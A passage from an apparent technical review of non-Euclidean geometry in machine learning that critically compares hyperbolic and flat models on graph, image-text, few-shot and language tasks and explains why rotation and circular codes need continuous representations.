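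Katsman and Gilbert then made the features depend on the tree, setting each node's features to γ times its parent's plus new random numbers. From γ = 0.4 upwards, the MLP solved the task without the graph, because the features alone were enough to identify a node's parent. The inner product of a node's features with its parent's is about 1,000γ, while for two unrelated nodes it is centred on zero with a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32. At γ = 0.4 the parent's inner product is more than twelve standard deviations above zero, so comparing inner products would identify the parent without any training. At γ = 0.05 it is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Katsman and Gilbert recommend such small values for harder benchmarks, and they recommend running a well-tuned MLP on any dataset before a graph network.

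### One hyperbolic layer on a flat network

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the margin argument for hyperbolic space, tested it on the same datasets. They left the graph network flat and added a single exponential map at the end, so only the final distances between nodes were hyperbolic. On Disease, this raised GCN from 87.1 to 94.9 and GAT from 89.9 to 97.5. A version that mixes flat and hyperbolic predictions separately for each node reached 98.1.

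None of these scores exceeds the repaired MLP's 98.7. Chen and colleagues use the same dataset, task and score as Katsman and Gilbert, but they do not state how they split the links into training and test sets, so differences of a point or so mean little. They also include no flat network that uses only the features. Their closest equivalent is a hyperbolic network without neighbour averaging, which scored 94.0 at 16 dimensions, while the flat GCN and GAT scored 82.4 and 82.8. This again suggests that the features contain most of the information needed for the task.

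The improvement from one extra layer is still evidence about geometry, since everything before that layer is the same. The size of the improvement depends on how good the flat baseline is, but the paper gives the flat GAT's score as 89.9 in one place and 79.7 in another. The layer also hurts performance on less tree-like data, lowering GCN's score from 95.8 to 92.0 on Citeseer, a network of scientific papers and their citations.

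*GGBall* includes a similar comparison for a model that compresses small graphs into codes and rebuilds them. On a set of graphs with tight communities, a flat copy had an error of 0.0457 in the number of links per node, against 0.0004 for the hyperbolic model, and an error of 0.76 in small connection patterns, against 0.0005. But the flat copy kept the hyperbolic model's training procedure, and nothing suggests that anyone tuned it separately. Graphs with tight communities are also not the tree-like data for which theory predicts such a gap. The gap is so large that it may be due more to a failed training run than to curvature.

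### Equal tuning for both sides

The most careful comparison so far is *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, by Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026). They gave every model the same tuning budget, chose settings on validation data, and averaged over ten splits of each dataset. They also corrected errors in earlier versions of the node-classification data for Disease and Airport. Their link-prediction scores are below. A lower hyperbolicity means a more tree-like graph.

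| Dataset (hyperbolicity) | MLP | Best flat graph network | HGCN | HyboNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (0) | 98.4 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Airport (2) | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Cora (4) | 90.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pubmed (4.5) | 94.5 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Citeseer (6.5) | 91.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 91.5 |

The tuned flat graph networks score far above the old figures of 64.7 and 69.8 on Disease, but hyperbolic graph networks still beat them by 4.7 points there and by 1.6 on Airport. On the three citation networks, the difference is small or the flat networks score higher. The MLP's score on Disease confirms Katsman and Gilbert's result, and its score on Airport is within half a point of the best model's. Compared with these flat baselines, Chen and colleagues' gains on Disease would shrink from about 8 points to 3 or 4, though the data splits may differ.

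The hyperbolic advantage nearly disappears in node classification. The best hyperbolic model is 1.0 point ahead of the best flat one on Disease, where scores vary by 3 to 6 points between splits, and behind on the other four datasets. The MLP scores 48.6 on the corrected Disease data and is no longer competitive, so Katsman and Gilbert's 80.3 on that task does not hold.

Naddeo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how much each one depends on distances in the graph. They score a link by the distance between its two nodes in the embedding, so an embedding that reproduces the graph's distances already predicts links well. A node classifier only has to separate the classes, so it can pull all nodes of a class together however far apart they are in the graph. The embeddings they trained for classification did not preserve the graph's distances in any of the spaces. They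 note that class labels arranged in a hierarchy could change this, but the standard benchmarks have no such labels.

Another test made the features less helpful by adding random noise to them on Disease and Airport. As the noise grew, the MLP fell behind the graph networks, while HyboNet kept the highest link-prediction scores and the most accurate distances. Hyperbolic space therefore does help on these tree-like graphs once a model has to rely on the graph.

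### Tasks that reward distances

Naddeo and colleagues trained hyperbolic and flat graph networks to predict the path length between two nodes. They used a tree of 781 nodes with random features and held out some pairs for testing. With three dimensions, the hyperbolic networks had much lower errors than the flat ones. The gap narrowed as dimensions were added, and at 128 dimensions all the models did about equally well. On a square grid of 784 points, the flat networks were better at every number of dimensions tested.

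In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the path lengths among the pairs to separate the effect of the graph's shape from the effect of the task. This kept the tree intact but made the targets meaningless. The hyperbolic advantage at three dimensions disappeared, and all models had nearly the same error.

Hyperbolic networks compared most favourably when the target was instead a node's distance from the root. The tree's root has 100 children, and every node in the next three levels has two. The table gives the mean absolute error over ten splits, with the best size between 16 and 128 dimensions in the last column.

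| Model | 3 dimensions | 16 to 128 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP (no graph) | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| GCN (flat) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| GAT (flat) | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| HGCN (hyperbolic) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| HyboNet (hyperbolic) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Here the flat models did not catch up when given more dimensions. They did not lack room, because a node's distance from the root is one number, which a single flat coordinate can hold. The flat networks could represent the answer but learned it less well from the same data, so this result is more likely than the WordNet results to show that hyperbolic models have an advantage in learning. The evidence comes from only one artificial tree, and the flat GAT's error varied widely between splits (standard deviation 0.13). Naddeo and colleagues know of no suitable real dataset for this kind of task.

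Strong curvature can also interfere with such predictions. A final layer that takes Poincaré coordinates directly as input treats distant points near the rim as close together. The limit that Naddeo and colleagues derive for this distortion contains a factor of 1/(1 − η²), where η is the largest coordinate radius of any node. If the farthest node is at hyperbolic distance 5 from the centre, this factor is about 38. HGCN avoids part of the problem by mapping points back to flat space before the last layer, but its accuracy still depended on the curvature, and it did well at a weak curvature of 0.1.

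## Do deep networks trained in hyperbolic space use its curvature?

Hyperbolic graph networks do best on trees, in few dimensions, when the task depends on distances. Researchers have also put hyperbolic layers into much larger networks that match images with captions, classify photographs or predict the next word. These networks often use hundreds of dimensions, and training can place their points anywhere in the space. Hyperbolic space is almost flat near the origin, so a network whose points stay there makes little use of the curvature.

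### Measuring the effective curvature

Write the curvature as −c, and let ρ be the length of a point's Lorentz coordinates without the extra coordinate x₀. To find out how much curvature a model actually uses, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, compute the dimensionless radius

u = √c · ρ.

If r is the point's distance from the origin, then u = sinh(√c·r), so close to the origin u is almost exactly √c times the distance. A hyperbolic circle of radius r around the origin has circumference 2πu/√c, and a flat circle of the same radius has circumference 2πr. The ratio of the two is the stretch factor

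u / asinh(u),

where asinh is the inverse of sinh. The exponential map at the origin lengthens a small sideways step by this factor and leaves steps straight outwards unchanged.

| u | √c × distance from the origin | Stretch factor | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 1.007 | 0.7% |
| 0.37 | 0.362 | 1.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.84 | 0.764 | 1.100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.135 | 13.5% |

Kim and colleagues treat a space as nearly flat while the stretch is below 10%. Distances between points are also close to their flat values when u is small. For two points at the same radius, 60 degrees apart, the hyperbolic distance differs from the flat one by 0.17% at u = 0.2 and by 3.8% at u = 1. A good tree embedding needs far larger values of u. In Sarkar's construction for a binary tree, with links of length 3.4, even the root's children lie at u = 15, where the stretch factor is 4.4.

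The curvature alone reveals little, because a model can make c ten times smaller and its coordinates √10 times longer without changing u.

### An audit of image-text models

OpenAI's CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. MERU, published in 2023, adds an exponential map after both networks and compares the resulting embeddings by hyperbolic distance. Its designers hoped that general captions such as "an animal" would settle near the origin and that specific captions and images would settle farther out.

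MERU encourages this order with entailment cones. Each general item y has a cone that opens away from the origin, and the specific items it covers should lie inside. Let φ be the angle at y between the direction straight away from the origin and the direction to a specific item x. Training penalises φ when it exceeds the cone's half-angle ω, which follows from

sin ω = 0.2/u,

where u is the dimensionless radius of y. HyCoCLIP (2025) also trains on parts of images and the phrases that describe them. PHyCLIP (2026) keeps this extra data and splits the space into 64 hyperbolic factors.

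In their July 2026 audit, Kim and colleagues measured seven released models from these three families. They also trained versions from scratch on 13.1 million image-text pairs, with three random starts for each base-size model. The largest u of any image in the released models was 0.37, which means a stretch of 2.2%. Typical images had u between 0.2 and 0.3, and typical captions between 0.10 and 0.19. In the base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the median ratio of hyperbolic to flat distance was 0.998 to 0.999. Kim and colleagues later measured UNCHA, a newer model with the same type of cone, and found median values of u up to 0.41 and a stretch of at most 2.65%.

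The released models' code stops c from falling below 0.1, and c had reached this floor in MERU and HyCoCLIP. To test whether the floor limited the models, Kim and colleagues lowered it to 0.001. In the base-size HyCoCLIP, c fell to 0.009, but the image vectors grew about threefold, so u barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, u fell from 0.297 to 0.178. HyCoCLIP's accuracy at finding captions for images rose by 1.6 points. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell by 0.35 points, about as much as it varied between random starts. So a tenfold change in curvature made little difference to HyCoCLIP's accuracy on these tests.

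### Cones that exclude almost nothing

The cone formula gives a half-angle of 30 degrees at u = 0.4 and 90 degrees at u = 0.2. Below 0.2 the sine would have to exceed 1, so the code keeps the half-angle at 90 degrees, and the cone covers half of the space. Nearly all the trained captions lie in this range. In the retrained HyCoCLIP models, at most 0.4% of cases violated the rule that an image should lie inside its caption's cone. This low rate is weak evidence of a well-learned hierarchy, because the rule is easy to satisfy when the cone covers half the space. An image only has to lie beyond the caption in roughly the same direction.

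Kim and colleagues therefore also looked for the hierarchy in the image dataset CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each with a broader parent class. They checked whether each class lay farther from the origin than its parent. This was true for 35% to 61% of pairs, depending on which base-size model they tested. Randomly re-pairing the classes gave about the same rates, so the models had not learned an order specific to the true pairs.

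Kim and colleagues also moved step by step from a specific concept towards the origin and checked whether the nearest concepts became more general, for example from *poodle* to *dog* to *mammal*. When only the concept's own ancestors were candidates, all four models in the main test showed some of this order. When all concepts were candidates, only the small MERU model did, and no model reached the level the researchers had set in advance for a usable hierarchy.

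The hyperbolic MERU models capture semantic relations better than CLIP by one measure. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the correlation between embedding angle and distance in WordNet was 0.49 for MERU and 0.37 for CLIP. But using the difference in vector length as well as the angle explained only about 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in WordNet distance. MERU's advantage is therefore in the directions of its vectors, which a flat model can represent just as well.

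### Why curvature falls during training

A model can satisfy the cone rule by placing specific items in the right directions or by widening every cone. Lowering c reduces u for all points at once, which widens the cones without the model learning anything about concepts. Kim and colleagues call this a low-curvature shortcut. They measured how strongly each part of the loss changed c in six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP. While c fell from 1 to 0.1, in about the first 7,500 of 500,000 steps, the cone loss pushed it down at every step. This push was typically about 10 to 140 times as strong as the push from the loss that matches images with captions.

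Without the cone loss, c still fell to its floor, but about 2,700 steps later. In these runs, the image embeddings briefly reached u of about 1.6 or 1.7, far enough from the origin for curvature to matter, and then moved back towards it. By step 11,000 u was about 0.34, and in two longer runs it was about 0.10 by step 40,000. Part of this contraction may come from weight decay or from the learned temperature that scales the distances, but Kim and colleagues did not separate these causes. Their result implies that a better cone loss alone would not keep a model in the curved region.

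Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, had already found that the curvature ends at its minimum. They also trained a flat version of CLIP without the usual normalisation of vectors to length 1. It performed at least as well as CLIP, and it represented hierarchical relations at least as well as MERU.

### What the audit could have missed

Kim and colleagues planted artificial signals of known size to find out how strong an order their test of class pairs could detect. The test found the signal in 80% of trials only when the true pairs followed the order about 13.5 percentage points more often than random pairs did. The largest gap in a released model was about 5 points, in the wrong direction. The test could therefore have missed a real but weaker order.

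Other tests did find small signals. In MERU, specific concepts lie slightly farther out than general ones within the same branch, and in all three families captions of whole images tend to have longer vectors than captions of their parts. The audit covers only three families trained in similar ways, so a model with a different design or dataset might still use the curvature. Kim and colleagues suspect that the constant in the cone formula determines where u settles, but they did not vary it.

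These models can still perform well when their space is nearly flat. When the query was a broad concept, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP found matching images with an average precision of 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for CLIP and MERU. MERU is also hyperbolic but, unlike HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, does not train on image parts and phrases, so the gain more likely comes from that extra data than from hyperbolic space. Kim and colleagues did not test this directly.

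### Repairing the cone loss

Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *ARGENT*, identified the same collapse independently. In their account, the vectors of general items shrink towards the origin until their cones cover half the space. This also lowers u, but by shortening ρ rather than reducing c. To prevent this, they drop the cone's half-angle from the loss and penalise the angle φ directly, however small it is. For two images or two texts, they multiply φ by 1 − e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. A part that shows almost the whole picture then incurs almost no penalty when it lies close to the whole.

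Without the cones, the points drift too far outwards, so Huynh and colleagues add a second penalty, ρ² − ln ρ, which is smallest at ρ = 0.71. At c = 0.1, the value the earlier models end up with, this corresponds to u = 0.22 and a stretch of 0.8%. The penalty therefore pulls the points back into the nearly flat region.

The largest ARGENT model scores 45.6% on ImageNet without training on its labels, compared with 43.9% for HyCoCLIP and 39.9% for CLIP. On a new test of hierarchy, it scores 99.5 out of 100, against 98.0 for HyCoCLIP and 60.4 for MERU. But this test scores each pair by the angle φ, which ARGENT's loss minimises, so some of the gain comes from how the test is scored. The only flat baseline is plain CLIP, which has no loss for hierarchy. The results show that the new loss improves on HyCoCLIP's, but not that it needs hyperbolic space.

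In November 2026, Byrman ran the missing control in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* Removing the exponential map from trained MERU, HyCoCLIP, ARGENT and PHyCLIP models did not change their scores. Byrman then trained flat models from scratch with the same hierarchy losses on CC3M, a smaller dataset of images and captions. The flat models matched the hyperbolic ones' scores and placed their points at the same distances from the origin. The two kinds of model were nearly indistinguishable over roughly the last 90% of training, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the points leave the curved region early. A flat model can therefore get the benefits of these losses, including ARGENT's, at least at the scale of CC3M.

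### The opposite drift: every image at one radius

A few years earlier, image classifiers had shown the reverse problem, with all their points at the edge of the allowed region. In few-shot classification, a model must sort images into classes it never saw in training, given only one or five labelled examples of each. A common method averages the examples of each class into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Hyperbolic versions of this method had seemed to beat flat ones by a wide margin.

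In *Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning*, Moreira, Costeira and colleagues (2023) checked where such models place their points. With 1,024 dimensions and one example per class, every bird image lay at the largest radius the code allowed, about 99.9% of the way from the centre of the Poincaré ball to its rim. There u is about 1,000, so the curvature is not negligible. But if all points lie at the same radius, the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between their directions, as it does in a flat model with vectors of fixed length. A shell of constant radius in hyperbolic space is an ordinary sphere when distances are measured along its surface.

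Moreira and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. First, in many dimensions, almost all the volume of a hyperbolic ball lies close to its surface, as it does in a flat ball. Second, the loss keeps falling as the classes move apart, so training pushes the points outwards, and the exponential map quickly brings them to the rim. Capping the length of the vectors before the map only made the points gather at the new limit.

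They then tested a flat model that rescales every vector to a fixed length. The table shows percent accuracy on five-way choices at 1,024 dimensions for CUB (200 bird species) and MiniImageNet (100 varied classes). The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.2 points.

| Test | Flat, squared distance | Best hyperbolic | Flat, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 1 example | 55.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
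| Birds, 5 examples | 78.8 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| MiniImageNet, 1 example | 49.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| MiniImageNet, 5 examples | 67.9 | 70.8 | 70.5 |

The earlier comparisons had used only the flat model with squared distance. Fixing the vector length and dropping the square raised its accuracy on birds with one example per class by 12.3 points, more than switching to hyperbolic space had. In some runs with fewer dimensions, the hyperbolic points did spread over a range of radii, but the fixed-length flat model usually still did better. On MiniImageNet with 128 dimensions and one example, for instance, it scored 50.2, while the better hyperbolic model scored 49.6. But with 256 dimensions and five examples, the hyperbolic model led by 0.3 points.

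Moreira and colleagues suggest why a hierarchy of radii may not suit photographs. A taxonomy of words has an entry for *bird*, but no single photograph shows a bird in general, so all images are leaves of the tree. In a balanced tree, all the leaves lie at the same distance from the root.

### Prototype classifiers with ordinary and scarce data

*Non-Euclidean Geometries for Prototype-Based Image Classification* (Fonio, Grosso and Bouchenak, January 2026) compares four geometries on ordinary image classification. All four versions use ResNet-18 and learn one prototype per class. The flat version uses plain distance because squared distance had done badly in earlier work. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images of everyday objects and animals, and Aircraft contains photographs of different models of aeroplane.

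| Geometry | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.8 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| Spherical | 94.7 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 39.1 |
| Hyperbolic, Lorentz | 93.7 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 39.7 |
| Hyperbolic, Poincaré | 94.6 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 40.6 |

Hyperbolic space is ahead only on CIFAR-100, by 0.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. The flat model leads clearly on Aircraft and CUB, although both datasets have explicit class hierarchies, which should favour hyperbolic space. Fonio and colleagues suggest that the curved spaces cannot use this hierarchy unless the training loss includes it.

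Fonio and colleagues cap the network's output at length 1 before the exponential map, which still allows values of u up to 3.6 and a stretch of up to 1.8, so a lack of curvature doesn't explain the Poincaré model's failure here. They also tuned the model with some care, giving its prototypes a separate optimiser with smaller steps. This improved its accuracy on every dataset, while a separate optimiser helped the flat model only on CUB.

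If hyperbolic space helped networks learn from fewer examples, its advantage should grow as data become scarce. Fonio and colleagues tested this with 5, 15 or 30 training images per class, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With five images per bird species, the flat model scored 35.0%, the spherical one 34.1%, the Lorentz one 27.0% and the Poincaré one 22.8%. The flat model had the highest average score in ten of the eleven combinations of dataset and training size. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 15 images per class, where the Poincaré model led by 1.0 point, within the variation between runs.

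Some of the gap may come from tuning. The loss divides every distance by a temperature, and Fonio and colleagues reused the temperatures that had worked best with the full data. On CUB with five images per class, the hyperbolic models did worse at low temperatures, and the Poincaré model's temperature was low. Searching again for the best temperature might narrow its 12-point gap. Hyperbolic models did better on some other measures. With the full data, the Lorentz model withstood deliberately altered images best on CIFAR-10. On CUB, it also had the largest difference in confidence between birds and unfamiliar images, but on Aircraft the flat model did best on this measure.

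### The case for hyperbolic language models

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, must move beyond flat space. In flat models, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters. He, Liu and colleagues expect a space that matches the data to hold the same information in fewer dimensions and so improve this scaling. They also expect mixed geometries to adapt better to varied data.

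Their theoretical support comes from bounds on distortion. To place n points at nearly equal distances from one another, with distortion 1 + ε, flat space needs a number of dimensions of order

log n / (ε² log(1/ε)).

For a vocabulary of 128,000 word pieces and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 510 dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. Large language models already use vectors with thousands of coordinates. The paper also gives the correct, slowly growing bound for binary trees, but as shown earlier, a tree with a million leaves fits into 768 flat dimensions with a distortion below 5. The bounds prove that flat space has a disadvantage, but it is modest at the width of these models, and the bounds don't predict how well a trained model will perform.

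*Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Patil, Zhang and colleagues, sorts the existing attempts into four families. Some add exponential and logarithmic maps to a flat network, some fine-tune a flat model with hyperbolic components, some compute in hyperbolic space throughout, and some adapt state-space models, an alternative to transformers. As part of its motivation, the survey cites a hyperbolic embedding of WordNet that beat a 200-dimensional flat one, but Bansal and Benton's tuned flat model has since overturned that result.

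HELM (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) is a language model of the third family, in which every layer is hyperbolic. It stores each word piece as a Lorentz point and uses versions of the standard transformer parts that also output Lorentz points. In the attention layer, which decides how much each word piece draws on the others, the weight falls as the squared hyperbolic distance between two points grows. One version, HELM-MiCE, has several specialised subnetworks, called experts, each with its own curvature, which starts between −0.1 and −2.0.

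One part of this design resembles the few-shot classifiers. Before each attention or expert layer, HELM rescales every point's coordinates other than x₀ to a common root-mean-square size. This puts all points at the same distance from the origin, apart from any learned rescaling of individual coordinates. The radius therefore cannot indicate how general a word is at that stage, though the next layer can change the distances again.

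He, Anand and colleagues trained HELM and flat models of equal size on the same 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of English Wikipedia, with the same vocabulary and training setup. The flat models follow the designs of the language models LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Parameters | Flat design | Flat | HELM |
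|---|---|---|---|
| 115 million | LLaMA | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 120 million | DeepSeek-V3 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1 billion | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9 | 24.9 |

The hyperbolic model leads in all three rows, and the flat controls are much closer to it in design than CLIP is to ARGENT. But one of the five tests has five answer options and the others have four, so random guessing would average 24.0%, and every model's average is within about one point of that. The largest difference on any test is 4 points, 27.4 against 23.4, on the science test OpenbookQA. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.7, so a gap of 4 points could easily arise by chance.

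He, Anand and colleagues also trained a version of HELM-MiCE in which every expert has curvature −1. It averaged 23.7, compared with 22.8 for the flat model and 24.2 for the version with varied curvatures. They write that it beat the flat model on all five tests, but in their results it scored 23.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the flat model scored 24.2. These differences are too small, and the scores too close to the guessing rate, to show which geometry is better. The error in predicting the next word of unseen text would be a more sensitive measure, because it depends on every word rather than on a few thousand answers.

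## What goes wrong when data lie on a circle or a sphere?

Hyperbolic space can stretch into flat space without tearing, so a flat model of a tree can still vary smoothly from point to point, even though the mismatch in curvature distorts distances. Circles and spheres close on themselves, and this mismatch in topology, the way a space connects to itself, breaks continuity. A loop of string shows the topological problem alone. Any short piece lies along a ruler with its length unchanged, but the whole loop fits only after a cut, and the two sides of the cut end up far apart.

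### The time of day as one number

Suppose a model must estimate the time of day from a photograph of a street, with time coded as minutes since midnight, from 0 to 1,439. The times 23:59 and 00:01 are two minutes apart, but their codes, 1,439 and 1, differ by 1,438. If the model can't distinguish a photograph taken at 23:59 from one taken at 00:01, the guess with the lowest squared error for both is the average of the two codes, 720, which is noon.

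More data cannot fix this. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that a continuous function from the circle to a single number must be wrong by half a turn somewhere. If the photograph depends only on the time t, in minutes, then the model's output f(t) returns to its starting value after 24 hours, while t has grown by 1,440, so the error f(t) − t has fallen by exactly 1,440. Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so the error passes through every value in between, and one of those values puts the model 12 hours off on the clock. Training can shorten the period in which the output runs back through the whole day, but can't remove it.

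The usual fix is to convert each time to an angle θ = 2πt/1,440 and code it as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. The codes for 23:59 and 00:01 are then (0.99999, −0.00436) and (0.99999, 0.00436), which are 0.0087 apart, the same distance as for any other pair of times two minutes apart. *Modeling Human Motion with Quaternion-based Neural Networks* (2019) recommends this pair for angles in general, and some language models learn similar circles for the days of the week without being given this coding. A program converts the network's output pair back to a time, so the output itself doesn't have to jump at midnight.

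Encoding the time of day as a sine and cosine pair removes the jump at midnight but doesn't preserve all distances. Midnight and 06:00 are 1.41 apart. Noon is twice as far from midnight in time, but its distance from midnight is 2 instead of 2.83, because the straight line cuts across the circle. The worst-case distortion, the largest ratio of distance along the circle to straight-line distance, is π/2, or about 1.57.

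A time of day can also be the input to a model. The function the model learns then doesn't need a jump, but *Learning with 3D rotations, a hitchhiker's guide to SO(3)* (Geist, Frey and colleagues, 2024) points out that encoding the input as a single number still puts some neighbouring values at opposite ends of the range. A model that has seen many examples from 23:50 learns little from them about 00:10. One remedy is to add copies of the data beyond the boundary, so that 00:10 also appears as minute 1,450.

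### Why four numbers are too few for a rotation

The orientation of an object in space has the same problem in a harder form. Any rotation in three dimensions is a turn about some axis by at most 180 degrees, so three numbers can describe it as a vector that points along the axis and whose length is the angle. But a turn of 180 degrees about an axis is the same as a turn of 180 degrees about the opposite axis. If an object turns steadily about one axis, its rotation vector therefore grows to length 180 and then jumps to point the opposite way.

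Two other common codes have similar faults. Euler angles describe an orientation by three successive turns about fixed axes. Each angle wraps round like the time of day, and when the middle turn is 90 degrees, infinitely many combinations of the other two give the same orientation. A unit quaternion uses four numbers whose squares add up to 1. For a turn by α about the axis (x, y, z) they are

(cos(α/2), x sin(α/2), y sin(α/2), z sin(α/2)).

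A unit quaternion describes an object's orientation with four numbers. Turning the object through 360 degrees brings it back to its starting orientation but changes the sign of all four. Every orientation therefore has two quaternions, q and −q, and any rule for choosing between them switches abruptly from one to the other at some orientations.

*On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that any representation of three-dimensional rotations by four or fewer real numbers must have a jump. The paper describes a representation by a function g that turns a rotation into a list of numbers and a function f that turns the list back into the rotation. The representation is continuous if g is. By a known result in topology, a continuous g can give every rotation a different list if the lists have five numbers, but not if they have four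 or fewer. Choy (2026), in *Training Without Orthogonalization, Inference With SVD*, credits this impossibility result to Stuelpnagel in 1964. Zhou and colleagues connected it to the errors that networks make.

Their main proposal uses six numbers. A rotation matrix has three columns, which give the directions that the object's own axes point in after the turn. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so the first two determine the third. The network outputs two vectors of three numbers each, a₁ and a₂, and a fixed procedure turns them into a rotation:

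1. Scale a₁ to length 1. This is the first column.
2. Subtract from a₂ its component along the first column, and scale the rest to length 1. This is the second column.
3. Take the cross product of the two columns to get the third.

The procedure fails only if one of the vectors is zero or the two are parallel. Zhou and colleagues also found a continuous code with five numbers, but it did no better than the six-number code.

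### Errors with each code

Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to read a rotation matrix and output the same rotation in a different format. With their five- and six-number formats, no error exceeded 2 degrees on 100,000 test rotations. With Euler angles, quaternions and the axis-angle format, most errors were under 25 degrees, but some reached 180.

Xiang and Li repeated the exercise with 100 million test rotations.

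| Code | Mean error (degrees) | Largest error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Euler angles | 0.737 | 179.998 |
| Quaternion | 0.332 | 179.9995 |
| Five numbers | 0.084 | 0.433 |
| Six numbers | 0.023 | 0.090 |
| Four quaternions and a selector | 0.023 | 0.106 |

The average quaternion error is small, so a developer who looks only at averages could miss the largest errors, which are near 180 degrees and unavoidable. As an object makes one full turn, its true quaternion, tracked continuously, ends at minus its starting value, while the network's output returns to where it started. The inner product of the two therefore changes sign, so it is zero at some point, and there the predicted orientation is off by 180 degrees. A loss that treats q and −q as equal doesn't help, because this network was already trained on the angle between the predicted and true rotations, which is the same for both. Geist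 and colleagues also conclude that changing the loss doesn't help.

The last row of the table shows another solution. Four networks each output a quaternion, and a classifier picks one of them. Each network makes its sweep in a different region, and the classifier avoids the one that is wrong. The jump still exists, but it is now in the classifier's choice, where it does no harm. Xiang and Li prove that four is the smallest number of networks that works for quaternions.

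A more realistic task is to find the rotation between two copies of a three-dimensional shape made of points. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on 2,290 aeroplane shapes and tested them on 400 others. When the network represented the rotation with six numbers, about 95% of its errors were below 5 degrees. With Euler angles, about 10% of the errors were above 25 degrees. *Deep Regression on Manifolds* (2021) repeated the task and found a mean error of 11.66 degrees with quaternions and 3.01 degrees with six numbers.

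The six-number code also fails when an object looks the same from several sides. A plain brick looks the same after half a turn about any of its three axes. If it turns slowly through 180 degrees, the input returns to its starting value, but a continuous prediction that follows the brick ends half a turn from where it began. Xiang and Li tested a shape with this symmetry and counted any orientation that looks right as correct. The largest error was 115.6 degrees with six numbers and 116.3 degrees with a quaternion. It fell to 3.1 degrees with four six-number outputs and a selector. A continuous code is therefore not enough, because the topology of the inputs also matters.

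### When the jump doesn't matter

*An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (Levinson, Esteves and colleagues, 2020) improved on the six-number code by using nine numbers. The network outputs a three-by-three matrix, and a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), is used to find the nearest rotation. For small random errors in the output, the expected squared error is half that of the six-number procedure, which relies mostly on its first vector. Geist and colleagues recommend either code for models that must predict arbitrary rotations.

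Researchers disagree about whether to apply the SVD during training. Choy shows that it discards six of the nine directions in which the training signal could correct the matrix, including those that would bring it closer to a rotation. When the output is far from any rotation, as it often is early in training, the SVD can also greatly magnify the signal. Choy therefore recommends training on the nine raw numbers and applying the SVD only after training. In Levinson and colleagues' shape-matching experiment, however, applying it throughout training gave the lowest errors, and applying it only afterward did about as well as the six-number code.

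Recent systems represent rotations in different ways. *SAM 3D* (2025), which reconstructs 3D objects from images, cut its rotation error from 17.96 to 15.54 by replacing quaternions with six numbers, and to 14.59 by also rescaling those numbers to a common range. The robot model *CogACT2* (2026) uses six numbers for the wrist and gripper but Euler angles for the finger joints. A finger joint bends through a limited range, so its angle need never wrap around.

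The jump can be harmless for robots because they usually move in small steps. A controller can output the next change in orientation instead of the orientation itself, and this change is rarely near 180 degrees. *SLA* (2026) compared four codes for these relative rotations on 50 simulated robot tasks. The average success rate was 79.2% with rotation vectors, 74.3% with quaternions, 65.5% with Euler angles and 62.9% with six numbers. Small steps explain why the jump did not hurt the discontinuous codes, but not why the six-number code had the lowest success rate.

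Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a possible reason why rotation vectors can work well for models that learn by trial and error. An untrained network's outputs are close to zero, and a rotation vector close to zero is a very small turn, which is a sensible starting point. A quaternion or matrix close to zero has to be scaled up to a valid rotation, and the result can be almost any turn. In their tests, small turns coded as rotation vectors were almost always best. On one task, the model scored −1 for every time step on which it was more than 0.1 radians from its target. It averaged −7.9 with these small turns and −29.4 with full rotation matrices. With another learning algorithm, matrices were slightly better, at −6.4 against −6.9.

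### Flat maps of the globe

The surface of a sphere has both problems. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous code that gives each place on Earth two numbers must give the same pair to at least two places on exactly opposite sides of the globe. Latitude and longitude avoid this only because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Representing each place by its three coordinates in space removes the jump.

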